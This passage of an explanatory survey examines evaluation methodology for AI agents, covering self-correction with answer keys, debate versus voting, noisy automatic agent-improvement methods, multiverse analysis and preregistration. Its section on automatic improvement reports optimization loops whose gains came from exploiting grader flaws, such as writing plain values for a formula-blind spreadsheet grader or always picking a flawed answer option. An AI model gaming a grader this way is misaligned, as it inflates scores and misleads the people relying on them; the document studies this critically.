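HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because its problems are short and the baseline can stop once its code passes the example tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that planning and reflection may help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. They also note that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beat GPT-4o even when GPT-4o used retries and reflection at the same computing cost. Still, their result shows that the three agents' HumanEval scores were not evidence for the ideas behind those agents.

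### Self-correction with the answer key

Some of the best-known early gains came from asking a model to review its own answer. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that two influential methods used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right. They ran the procedure with and without the key. The table covers school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), with up to two rounds of review.

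| Model and question set | First answer | Reviewed, with the key | Reviewed twice, without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When the answer key is used to revise only wrong answers, the score can't fall. Each CommonSenseQA question has five options, so a program that picked a random untried option after each wrong answer would fix half of the errors in two rounds, on average. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by reviewing. It would raise GPT-4 to 91.0%, above its actual 85.5%.

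Without the answer key, the models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

They found a different fault in a third method, Self-Refine, on a task that asks for a text using every item on a list of concepts. The first prompt left out instructions that the feedback prompt then supplied, so the review step mostly made up for a poor first prompt. In their rerun with the original prompts, review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and review lowered that to 75.1 while using seven calls.

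These models are three years old, and later ones, trained to reason at length, may review their work better. The two design faults can affect a test of any model.

### Debates and simple votes

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The obvious baseline is self-consistency, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is chosen. An early debate paper compared three debating agents with a vote among three answers, although the debate used more model calls. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of the original 100, and gave both methods the same number of responses.

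| Responses per question | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

Debate using nine responses scores about the same as a vote over three. Debate did beat a single answer (76.7%), so the original gain was real, but the extra answers alone would explain it.

*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) widened the comparison to more debate methods and question sets. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate beat a vote in 3 of 28 comparisons, which covered four debate methods on seven question sets. In the largest win, though, ChatEval scored 57.9% on a set of exam questions where the vote scored 42.5%. The paper recommends model heterogeneity, which means letting different models debate instead of copies of one.

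*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate between copies of a model with solitary review, in which each copy reviews its own answer. On a set of difficult general-knowledge questions, solitary review matched or beat debate for all three models tested. The worst case for debate was Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic word problems, where debate scored 20.7%, compared with 24.7% for a single unreviewed answer and 48.3% for solitary review. Debate used more than twice as many tokens as solitary review.

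Solitary review doubled the score there, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it did harm. The two results do not directly contradict each other, since the models, prompts and questions all differ, but they make it unsafe to assume that a finding about self-correction in one setting holds in another.

### Seven ways of improving an agent automatically

In the largest re-test of agent gains, *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (November 2026) studied methods that improve an agent without retraining its model. In these methods, a language model proposes a change to the agent's prompt, skills (written instructions for kinds of task), memories or scaffold code. The software then tests the changed agent and usually keeps the change if the score goes up. GEPA, the prompt-improving tool that Hu and Tang also tested, works this way.

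Zeng and colleagues ran seven such methods with six models on four benchmarks, though not in every combination. They ran each combination they tested at least eight times, for 1,030 independent runs. They then scored each run's final product 8 or 16 times on tasks the method had not seen, which took over 2.1 million attempts.

They also surveyed the main results tables of nine papers in this field, including those that introduced the seven methods. Across 171 results, the proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ran from 1.2 to 6.6. None of the results had a variance estimate, and only six, all from one paper, were averaged over more than one run. Most papers gave a single score without stating the number of runs, which the survey counts as one run. In 15 columns of the results tables, the strongest competitor scored no better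 than an agent that nobody had tried to improve, which suggests that some competitors were badly set up.

### Two kinds of noise

A reported score for one of these methods varies for two reasons. Testing the same finished prompt twice gives different results because the agent behaves differently each time. Running the whole method twice also produces two different prompts, and one may really be better. Zeng and colleagues write σ for the standard deviation of the first kind and τ for the second. For a method run once and tested once,

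variance of the reported score = σ² + τ²

They estimate σ² from the variance of repeated scores for the same product. To estimate τ², they take the variance of the products' average scores and subtract the noise that remains in those averages, which is σ² divided by the number of times they tested each product.

A developer comparing two particular prompts needs to account only for σ, but someone claiming that one method beats another needs to account for both kinds of variation, because the next user of the method will get a different prompt.

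The second kind can be very large. On OfficeQA, which has questions about US Treasury documents, a scaffold-rewriting method called Meta-Harness averaged 22.6% with GPT-5.4 nano, up 3.8 points from 18.8% for the original scaffold. Its τ was 12.3 points, so one lucky run could have reported a gain several times the average.

### The runs needed for a 3.4-point lead

Bjarnason and colleagues' formula for the number of runs needed to detect a true lead of Δ also works here, with τ² added for the variation between runs of the method:

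runs per method = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²)

On Terminal-Bench, the typical standard deviation of a single reported score is about 4.1 points, so σ² + τ² is about 16.8. To test the median published lead of 3.4 points, each method needs 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 16.8 ≈ 22.8 runs, which rounds up to 23. The table gives the numbers for all four benchmarks at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of published leads.

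| Benchmark | Lead of 1.2 points | Lead of 3.4 points | Lead of 6.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household chores) | 152 | 19 | 6 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 |

Testing each product more often reduces the number of runs needed, because it shrinks the σ² part of the variance. A typical method on Terminal-Bench has σ of about 3.8 and τ of about 1.5. If the tester scores each product eight times, the variance falls from about 16.7 to 2.25 + 14.4 / 8, or about 4.1, and six runs are enough. One improvement run there uses about 43 million tokens, so the total for each method's runs falls from roughly 990 million tokens to 260 million, but the number of test attempts doubles, from about 1,200 to 2,500.

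Zeng and colleagues also simulated a results table with one run per method. The truly best of the four methods ranked first 51% to 73% of the time on the first three benchmarks, compared with 25% by chance. On Terminal-Bench it ranked first only 33% of the time, so a published ranking would be close to random. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though, a reader who picked the wrong method there would have lost little, because the best of the four beat the unimproved agent by only 1.0 point.

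### One sentence in place of the whole method

Some published gains are far too big to be noise. The reported gains for SkillOpt-Lite, a method that rewrites a skill document, were 36 to 45 points on SpreadsheetBench, and Zeng and colleagues measured gains of 29 to 38 points in their own runs on that benchmark. They audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks.

They first read the improved prompts and skills, picked the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added it as a single rule to the original agent. They did not revise the rules after seeing results. Across 27 model-benchmark pairs with a gain above 3 points, the rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

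Most of these rules exploited a quirk of the grading. The SpreadsheetBench grader that came with one method read formula cells without calculating them and counted any answer written as a formula as empty, so the rule told the agent to write plain values. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the grader accepted only a bare whole number.

The second step was to fix the marking and score the same products again. This meant recalculating the spreadsheets, as the official version of the benchmark does, and judging answers by their meaning instead of requiring an exact text match. The table shows the results for five of the benchmarks with GPT-5.4 nano.

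| Benchmark | Original agent | After the method | Original plus one rule | Original, repaired marking | After the method, repaired marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 58.0% | 64.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 32.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 61.0% | 82.0% | 79.9% | 88.3% | 88.1% |
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 40.2% | 63.6% | 58.4% | 77.0% | 82.8% |
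| LiveMathematicianBench | 29.0% | 56.1% | 28.3% | 49.6% | 47.9% |

The original agent had already been getting most of the AIME problems right. Across all pairs with repaired marking, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The flaw in LiveMathematicianBench is an option saying that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. It appears in 85 of the 177 published questions and is the right answer in all 85, so the repair scores only the questions without it. The single rule telling the model to choose this option failed here because GPT-5.4 nano mostly ignored it, choosing the option on 4% of the relevant questions. With the full skill document, which gave a reason and repeated the instruction, the model chose it on 67%. The method had found both the trick and a wording that the model followed more often.

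The repairs are stronger evidence than the 90% figure that a gain was spurious. The rules behind that figure came out of the improved products, so the methods did find them. A one-sentence improvement can also be genuine. On PUPA, a privacy test, the sentence tells the model to remove personal details from requests it sends to an outside service, which is what the test is meant to reward.

The fall to 0.8 points, however, comes only from the eight benchmarks in the audit where Zeng and colleagues found a flaw. They found none in the other four (PUPA, ALFWorld, IFBench and HoVer), where the gains of 2.7 to 18.3 points still stand.

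### The gains that survived

On HotpotQA, GEPA's prompts kept a gain of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair. Zeng and colleagues traced this to better searching, which raised the share of needed articles the agent found by about 10 points. On HoVer, a fact-checking test, the prompts gained 8 to 13 points for a similar reason. They told the agent to look for the articles still missing instead of restating the claim. For two of the three models, a single rule recovered only about 40% of the HoVer gain, so those prompts contained several useful instructions.

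Other surviving gains are less impressive on inspection. About 6 points remain on SpreadsheetBench, but Zeng and colleagues trace them to avoiding functions that the repaired grader's software cannot calculate. On ALFWorld, two scaffold-rewriting methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. However, the starting scaffold kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and changing only this setting gained 29 points. Much of the gain came from a weak starting point, as in metric learning.

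The team also reran the methods with the repaired grading from the start, to see whether the methods would find other improvements. On OfficeQA and SpreadsheetBench, the methods that rewrite text gained at most 1.9 points, except for one gain of 5.8. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 28 points of room to improve and GPT-5.6 Luna had 46, but the best methods gained only 1.0 and 3.6 points, respectively.

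### Why the methods stall

Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that the methods propose useful changes but cannot identify them because the scores are noisy. Their best evidence comes from 32 improvement runs on Terminal-Bench. The methods had recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers retested every intermediate version eight times per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The methods had kept versions that scored well by chance, as in Hu and Tang's loops.

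Their evidence that useful changes exist is weaker. They generated 100 skill documents and tested each one 160 times on ten tasks. The best scored 57.5%, against an average of 49.2%. But chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of roughly 3 to 4 points, so the best of 100 equally good documents would score some 7 to 10 points above the average. A better comparison picks the best document separately for each task and subtracts the lead that identical documents would show by chance. The remaining lead is about 3.4 points, which is real but small.

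They also report that the usual selection rules chose the better of two documents only about half the time. That test compared documents one task at a time, mostly on a single pass-or-fail result. A real run adds up results over 18 or more tasks, so the test probably understates how well the rules work.

A direct test supports the explanation. Scoring each proposed change 16 times instead of once raised SkillOpt-Lite's final score on Terminal-Bench, averaged over 16 runs, from 61.4% to 64.4%.

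The study did not test methods that retrain the model, or methods that evolve a program against an exact, repeatable score, where noise should matter much less. Its evidence on selection comes from Terminal-Bench alone, and it did not audit that benchmark for grading flaws. For nine of the twelve audited benchmarks, it used prompts and skills that other teams had released, some of them written for an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. These may have raised scores less on the newer models than they did originally. The study did not examine hand-designed memory systems such as Mem0 or Zep, which have not been re-tested on this scale.

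## What does a multiverse analysis show that one comparison hides?

Even a fairer re-test depends on a single set of choices. Musgrave and colleagues gave all 13 image-training rules the same network and tuning, but the ranking might have been different with another network. In a multiverse analysis, a tester runs every reasonable set of choices and reports all the results, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on particular choices.

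Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel introduced the method under this name in 2016. They re-examined a psychology study that had linked women's political preferences to their menstrual cycle and relationship status. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* that the finding was highly sensitive to small decisions, above all the definition of "single".

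### From a list of choices to a curve

Suppose a team wants to know whether its memory system beats verbatim retrieval on LongMemEval. It lists two embedding models, three answering models, two retrieval budgets and two sets of judge instructions, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 specifications. An option belongs on the list if reviewers would accept it in a paper that used no alternative.

Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method for several disciplines, that options which are fine separately may not be fine together. Here the larger budget might overflow the context window of the smallest answering model, so the team excludes four of the 24 specifications and records why. It then runs the other 20 and calculates the memory system's lead in each.

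Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published a way of plotting these leads, the specification curve, in 2020. The team sorts the 20 leads from lowest to highest and draws them as a rising line of dots. Under the dots is a grid with one row for each option, where marks show which options produced each dot. If the marks for the weaker embedding model all sit at the right-hand end, the memory system's lead is large only when its baseline uses that model, which a table with one row of results could not show.

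### Testing the whole curve

Even a worthless system will come out ahead in some specifications, so the team also needs to know whether chance could explain the curve as a whole. Simonsohn and colleagues' test summarizes the curve, for example by its median, and estimates how often a summary that extreme would appear if the true effect were zero in every specification.

If two systems that answer the same questions are equally good, it makes no difference which answer carries which name, so the team can simulate this case by swapping labels. For each question, the computer swaps the two systems' results with 50% probability, making the same swap in every specification. It then recalculates the whole curve and its median. After several thousand rounds, the p-value is the share of shuffled curves whose median is at least as high as the real curve's.

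An invented example has six questions and two specifications, a strict judge and a lenient one. A question scores +1 if only the new system gets it right and −1 if only the baseline does.

| Question | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 5 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The total is +7. Swapping the labels on a question reverses the sign of its whole row, so there are 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. Only four of them reach +7 or more, which gives p = 4/64, or about 6%. Treating the nine non-zero entries as separate tests would give 10 outcomes out of 512, or about 2%. The second judge added little evidence, because it mostly marked the same answers the same way.

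With a single specification, randomly swapping the two systems' results on each question amounts to McNemar's test, which Wang used. On LoCoMo, each swap should cover a whole conversation, because results on questions about the same conversation are correlated. Ten conversations allow only 1,024 combinations of swaps, but that is enough for a p-value as low as 0.001.

A significant specification curve doesn't show which specifications have a real effect. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) tried to identify them with e-values, an alternative to p-values that is easier to combine when tests overlap. The method had only moderate power unless samples or effects were large. It also did slightly worse than a standard correction of the p-values, except in large multiverses.

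### Nine comparisons from one table

Wang's MemDelta study changed one component of a memory test at a time, and its results form a small multiverse. Mem0 and three baselines answered the same 88 questions, 68 of which need information from one session and 20 from several. Comparing Mem0 with each baseline on all the questions, the single-session ones and the multi-session ones gives nine comparisons. Mem0's lead in each is the difference between the published percentages, in points, with the difference in correct answers in brackets.

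| Baseline | All 88 questions | 68 single-session | 20 multi-session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | +12.5 (11) | +16.1 (11) | 0 (0) |
| Retrieval, MiniLM embeddings | +11.3 (10) | +11.7 (8) | +10 (2) |
| Retrieval, OpenAI embeddings | −1.2 (−1) | 0 (0) | −5 (−1) |

Sorted from lowest to highest, the leads are −5, −1.2, 0, 0, +10, +11.3, +11.7, +12.5 and +16.1. The median is +10, and five of the nine are positive. A paper could truthfully report any one of them, and a reader who saw only the +16.1 could not tell that another comparison gave −5.

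The grid under the curve would show that all five of Mem0's positive leads are against full context or MiniLM retrieval. On average, Mem0 leads full context by 9.5 points and MiniLM retrieval by 11.0, but trails retrieval with OpenAI embeddings by 2.1. The choice of baseline accounts for 66% of the variation among the nine leads, the question set for 20%, and the interaction between them for the remaining 14%.

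These nine cells are far from independent. The "all questions" column combines the other two, so Mem0's 10-question lead over MiniLM is the sum of its 8-question lead on single-session questions and its 2-question lead on multi-session ones. The other six cells compare the three baselines with the same 88 answers from Mem0. If Mem0 had got one more multi-session question wrong, six of the nine leads would have fallen, three of them by 5 points.

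So no one can assign a probability to "five out of nine". A label-swapping test doesn't suit the whole table either, because the three baselines are different systems. It would have to compare Mem0 with each baseline separately, as Wang did for retrieval with OpenAI embeddings.

### Optimisers and batch sizes

Bell and colleagues brought the method to machine learning. One of their cases was a dispute over optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. An earlier paper had found that SGD with momentum, a simple optimiser, beat the popular Adam. Two replications then found that the advantage disappeared after tuning epsilon, one of Adam's minor settings.

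Bell and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with many combinations of epsilon and learning rate (the size of each adjustment). SGD performed better across a wide band of learning rates from about 0.001 upwards. Adam performed better below that, and possibly at the very highest rates, where the estimates were uncertain. The learning rate accounted for about 99% of the variation in the gap between the optimisers, while epsilon, the setting that the original paper and its critics had argued about, accounted for almost none. So each side could point to settings that supported it.

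The other case concerned batch size, the number of examples a network sees before each update to its weights. Many researchers had reported that large batches make a network worse on new data. Bell and colleagues varied batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, across three networks and three image datasets. On the two datasets where training worked, accuracy stayed high with large batches if they also raised the learning rate.

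Their formal test gave only weak evidence for this interaction, with odds of about 1.7 to 1 in its favour, or 3 to 1 without the third dataset, on which no network learned anything useful. Before the analysis, they discarded 115 of 224 runs for not fitting the training data closely enough. That rule is defensible, but it is another choice the multiverse did not vary.

Bell and colleagues could not run every combination, because some settings can take any value in a range. They trained networks at a few dozen points and fitted a statistical model to predict the results in between. They chose new points where the model's predictions were most uncertain, whereas ordinary tuning does most of its runs near the best score found so far.

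### One benchmark, 288 rankings

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, came closest to what happens on a leaderboard. They took a finished benchmark of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, tested on 18 datasets. Herrmann had led the original study, and the team was not trying to discredit it. They varied four choices:

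- which datasets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients)
- which of two accuracy measures to use
- how to fill in a score when a method crashed (four ways)
- how to combine scores across datasets (four ways, including the mean and the median)

That makes 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings of the same 13 methods. Eight methods came first in at least one ranking, and four others had a best rank of second. The remaining method, a reference that ignores everything known about the individual patient, had a best rank of third. Ten methods came last or joint last at least once.

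A researcher is unlikely to try all 288 combinations to find a flattering one, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a researcher who favours one method and goes through the four choices in turn, each time keeping the option that helps that method most. For 8 of the 13 methods, this reached the best rank found in any of the 288 combinations, and for three more it came within one place of it. Eleven of the methods needed no more than two changes.

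The accuracy measure and the choice of datasets moved the rankings most, and the treatment of crashes moved them least. Ranks exaggerate these effects, because methods with nearly equal scores can trade many places. But the rankings weren't arbitrary, since one method that uses only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of them. A reader who sees only one ranking on a leaderboard cannot tell whether a method does well under many combinations of choices or came first because of a lucky one.

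### Thirty-two scaffolds

The nearest thing to a multiverse analysis of agent scaffolds is *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, May 2026). It tests all 32 scaffolds that can be made by switching five common components on or off: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The benchmarks are HotpotQA, scored by word overlap from 0 to 1, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

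All five components are blocks of text in the prompt. "Memory" is a short instruction to keep track of facts, with nothing stored outside the conversation, so the results are weak evidence about products such as Mem0. The tools block also contains the command for submitting an answer. Scaffolds without this block scored close to zero on HotpotQA, which partly explains why tools look so valuable.

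Liu first ran each scaffold once on 100 questions, then repeated the main scaffolds with ten random seeds using the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows some of the HotpotQA scores.

| Scaffold | 8B, one seed | 8B, ten seeds | 70B, one seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.369 |
| Tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.220 | 0.441 |
| Planning, tools, reasoning, reflection | 0.254 | 0.170 | 0.434 |
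| Tools, reflection | 0.212 | 0.193 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.177 | 0.372 |
| Planning, tools | 0.204 | 0.222 | 0.399 |
| Tools, memory | 0.180 | 0.227 | 0.412 |

With the 8B model, tools alone scored 0.056 higher than the full scaffold over ten seeds (p = 0.023). Adding reflection to tools clearly lowered the score (p = 0.008). Adding either planning or structured reasoning to tools lowered the score only slightly, but adding both lowered it to 0.181 (p = 0.001). On the mathematics problems, the full scaffold solved 24%, and removing planning raised this to 42%.

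The ten-seed column also shows that a multiverse can mislead badly when each cell has one run. On the single seed, adding memory to tools seemed to lower the score by 0.104, the largest drop from adding any one component. Over ten seeds, the drop was 0.006. The scaffold with planning, tools, reasoning and reflection ranked third of the 32 on the single seed, but its ten-seed average was the lowest of the eleven that Liu lists. One of Liu's main examples of a component that changes from harmful to helpful depends on that third-place score, so the change may well be noise.

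The best set of scaffold components depended on the model. Tools alone came first with the 8B model but second to last with the 70B version, among the 16 scaffolds that had tools. Adding reflection helped the 70B model by about as much as it had hurt the smaller one. But the 70B results come from one seed, and the gap between that model's best scaffold and the full one is not significant (p = 0.13). With Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, Liu tried eight sets and found almost no differences, with tools alone scoring 0.396 and the full scaffold 0.398. When Liu rephrased the prompts, tools alone still beat the full scaffold each time, but the order of the other scaffolds changed a good deal.

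Liu emphasises that in every setting the best smaller set matched or beat the full scaffold. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are 31 smaller sets, and even if no component did anything, the best of the 31 would nearly always beat the full scaffold by chance. The comparison of tools alone with the full scaffold over ten seeds is better evidence. The difference is still narrowly significant without the seed that suggested the comparison (p = 0.046).

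A full grid can also find combinations that a tester would miss by adding one component at a time. Liu says this happens on the mathematics problems, where a tester who started with tools would stop there, at 22%. But the published scores suggest the tester would continue, because adding reflection raises the score to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the highest of all 32 combinations.

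### How unusual is the reported analysis?

Readers usually have one published result and no multiverse to compare it with. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) propose using AI agents to build the multiverse, then calculating an "m-value" that measures how extreme the published result is within it.

Let t be the reported result, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from all the reasonable ones, run on the same data. Then

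m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

An m-value compares the published analysis with other possible analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value compares the observed result with results the same analysis might give on new data. If the published analysis is typical, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has only a 5% chance of being below 0.05.

Agentic Bootstrap estimates it in three steps. First, a language model writes short personas with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one. Several agents with each persona then analyse the data in ten rounds of ten specifications, and the software logs everything they try. Finally, a different model reviews each specification and removes those with serious errors.

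Miao and colleagues applied this to whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, a question that many human teams had already studied with the same survey data. Of roughly 6,000 specifications, 4,392 passed review. Their estimated effects ranged from strongly negative to significantly positive, and 71% were negative. The whole set cost about $100. The researchers then placed 897 analyses by 42 human teams on this scale, and 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, nearly three times the share expected from typical analyses. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

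Miao and colleagues read this as a sign of selective reporting, which is plausible but not the only explanation. About 20% of the human analyses used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, so some may look extreme only because the agents covered a narrower range of analyses. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) likewise found, in a pilot study with 150 agents, that the agents used fewer approaches than human teams had. But when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with another company's agent and model, 93% of the verdicts at the 0.05 level stayed the same.

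*Inference after coding agents* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, which applies however good the agents are. The m-value depends on the reference set, which the tester creates by choosing the personas. A low m-value also doesn't show whether the evidence for the result is strong, since an analysis may be unusual because it's better than the rest.

Miao and colleagues suggest extending the idea to AI evaluations, where the choices would be benchmarks and metrics. Wang's nine leads show how this would work in a small case. One of the nine is as high as +16.1, so its m-value is 2 × 1/9 = 0.22. The −5 has the same m-value, although it comes from the best-matched baseline and the +16.1 doesn't. An m-value of 0.05 requires at least 40 specifications, so no result among nine could look extreme.

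### Different questions in one curve

The most serious objection to multiverse analysis is that the specifications may not all answer the same question. Del Giudice and Gangestad argued in 2021 that it isn't enough for each option to be defensible by itself. Options belong in one multiverse only if there is good reason to treat them as interchangeable. They describe three ways for options to fail, and agent tests offer examples of each:

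- They measure different things. Retrieval recall and judged answers are both standard scores for a memory system, but MemPalace had a high recall and a much lower answer accuracy.
- They estimate different effects. Comparing Mem0 with full context asks whether a memory system can replace the history. Comparing it with verbatim retrieval asks whether rewriting the text helps.
- They differ in precision. One question is worth 5 points in Wang's multi-session set and 1.5 in the single-session set.

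By this standard, Wang's nine cells should be split into at least two multiverses, one for each kind of baseline. The spread in the first would then help show the effect of replacing the history, and the spread in the second the effect of embeddings. A single median of +10 doesn't separate these effects. Tests of a model, a whole agent and robustness should also be kept apart, because they hold different things fixed.

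*What's a multiverse good for anyway?* (Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman) describes a political science case in which a set of multiverse analyses found that results varied enormously. When Auspurg (2025) reanalysed the data to answer one precise question, many of the models no longer made sense, and those models had produced much of the variation.

Gelman, who helped introduce the method, and his co-writers defend it for the narrower purpose of criticizing published studies. A multiverse used this way can include analyses that answer different questions, provided the original researchers might plausibly have tried them, and it shows how much freedom those researchers had. It becomes misleading when a researcher treats the same analyses as a measurement of the truth. In the Mem0 comparison, the nine leads are therefore good evidence that the choice of baseline could decide the headline result,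 but poor evidence of how much Mem0 helps.

### Bad specifications, and who chooses the list

A multiverse can also contain specifications that are wrong. If a team compared MemOS with plain retrieval in 20 settings and left the faulty default reranker on in half of them, half of the results would reflect that configuration mistake. The analysis would still look thorough, and readers would find 20 analyses harder to criticise than one.

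Gao and Xiao try to prevent this by judging every option before running it. In their system, one AI agent lists the choices open to a published paper, another rates each option against Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria, a third runs the surviving combinations, and a fourth checks the third's work. They applied it to ten studies from a management journal, producing 1,755 estimates at a cost of tens of dollars per paper. The system reproduced every paper's original figures. Valid specifications mostly kept the published direction but often lost statistical significance, and the share that kept both ranged from 0% to 78% across the papers.

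However, screening shifts the dispute to whether the screener's judgments are correct. In three of the ten papers, the rating agent rejected the paper's own main choice as invalid. The agent may have been right, but the original researchers would presumably disagree, and a human reviewer might side with either.

So whoever draws up the list of specifications has degrees of freedom too. Leaving one baseline out of Wang's table is enough to show how much this matters:

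| Baseline left out | Median of the remaining six leads |
|---|---|
| None (all nine leads) | +10 |
| MiniLM retrieval | 0 |
| Full context | +5 |
| OpenAI retrieval | +11.5 |

Each of these lists would look reasonable in a paper. Rohrer and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind over teenagers and screens. Orben and Przybylski ran a specification curve on three large surveys and concluded that any link between digital technology and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues objected to some of their choices, ran their own curve on the same surveys, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. The curves helped show that the two groups disagreed about whether to average across all teenagers and all technology.

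Even when the list of options is well chosen, the share of positive leads in a curve depends on how many options the tester listed under each choice. Adding a second weak baseline would raise the share without changing the system, so a curve in which 80% of the leads are positive doesn't mean the system is 80% likely to help. A more careful reading treats each justified specification as a possible answer and reports the range, though few people would want to report one as wide as Mem0's, which runs from −5 to +16.

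A multiverse analysis covers one dataset, and its findings may not hold for another. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, built multiverses for ten psychology experiments that many laboratories had repeated with the same instructions, 211 samples in all. An analysis choice that raised the effect in one laboratory often failed to do so in the next. The influence of a choice also varied in memory tests. The embedding model mattered less on Wang's full 500 questions than on the 88, and less still in He and colleagues' stronger pipeline. A team that finds the decisive choice on LongMemEval should check it on a second benchmark before telling others to control for it.

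### What it would cost

Miao and colleagues' multiverse took little compute because the data already existed and each specification was a short calculation. In an agent test, a new specification may require running the agents again.

The time and money a multiverse analysis takes depend mostly on which choices the tester varies. At Wang's estimate of two hours and at least 50 cents per history, storing all 500 LongMemEval histories in Mem0 would take 1,000 hours of processing and at least $250 for each version of the write path. Crossing two extraction models with two embedding models would make four versions, which would cost at least $1,000 before any questions were answered. To vary choices on the read path, such as the retrieval budget and the answering model, the tester can reuse the stored memories and generate only new answers.

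Some choices can be varied with almost no extra computation. Nießl and colleagues got their 288 rankings from the results of one finished benchmark. A tester who has saved every answer can change the question set, the exclusions and the averaging method in the same way, and can rescore the answers with a second judge, paying only for the judge's calls.

Liu's single-seed grid took 3,200 attempts per benchmark and model, and its estimate of the effect of memory was badly wrong. Running all 32 scaffolds with ten seeds would have taken 32,000 attempts, so Liu repeated only 16 of them. A tester with a limited budget is probably better off making the same compromise, running fewer specifications, chosen because they could plausibly change the conclusion, and repeating each enough times to tell a real difference from variation between reruns.

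## Does preregistration solve the problem?

A tester who can run only a few specifications has to choose among them, and anyone who chooses after seeing the scores can pick those that favor the new system. With preregistration, researchers make the choice before they collect data. They write down their hypotheses, design and analysis, and deposit the file in a public archive that records the date. Readers can then compare the published paper with the plan.

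In the invented example of 24 independent specifications with no true gain, a team that preregisters one and reports it regardless of the outcome cuts its chance of a significant result from 71% to 5%. But the preregistration date shows only when the team made its choices. The chosen specification may still use a weak baseline, a faulty judge or a retrieval budget that no user would want.

### The case for and against

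Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues made the best-known case for preregistration in *The Preregistration Revolution* (2018). They distinguish prediction, where researchers form a hypothesis before seeing the data and then test it, from postdiction, where they form the hypothesis after seeing the data. Both are useful, but a p-value has its usual meaning only for predictions, because a hypothesis drawn from a set of data also fits the chance patterns in that data. In hindsight, researchers easily mistake one for the other, and a dated plan records which hypotheses came first. Nosek and colleagues accept that plans often have to change, and ask researchers to report the changes.

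Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues argued in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020) that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its statistical model follows from a theory. If that link is weak, choosing the analysis in advance does little good, and they saw no reason why writing a plan should lead to a better theory.

This objection applies well to memory research. A team could register the hypothesis that its system will beat verbatim retrieval on LoCoMo without explaining why it should, and a win would then be weak evidence of how the system would do on another benchmark. A team that expects extracted facts to help because they take up less room than raw text should also predict that the advantage will be greatest when the retrieval budget is small.

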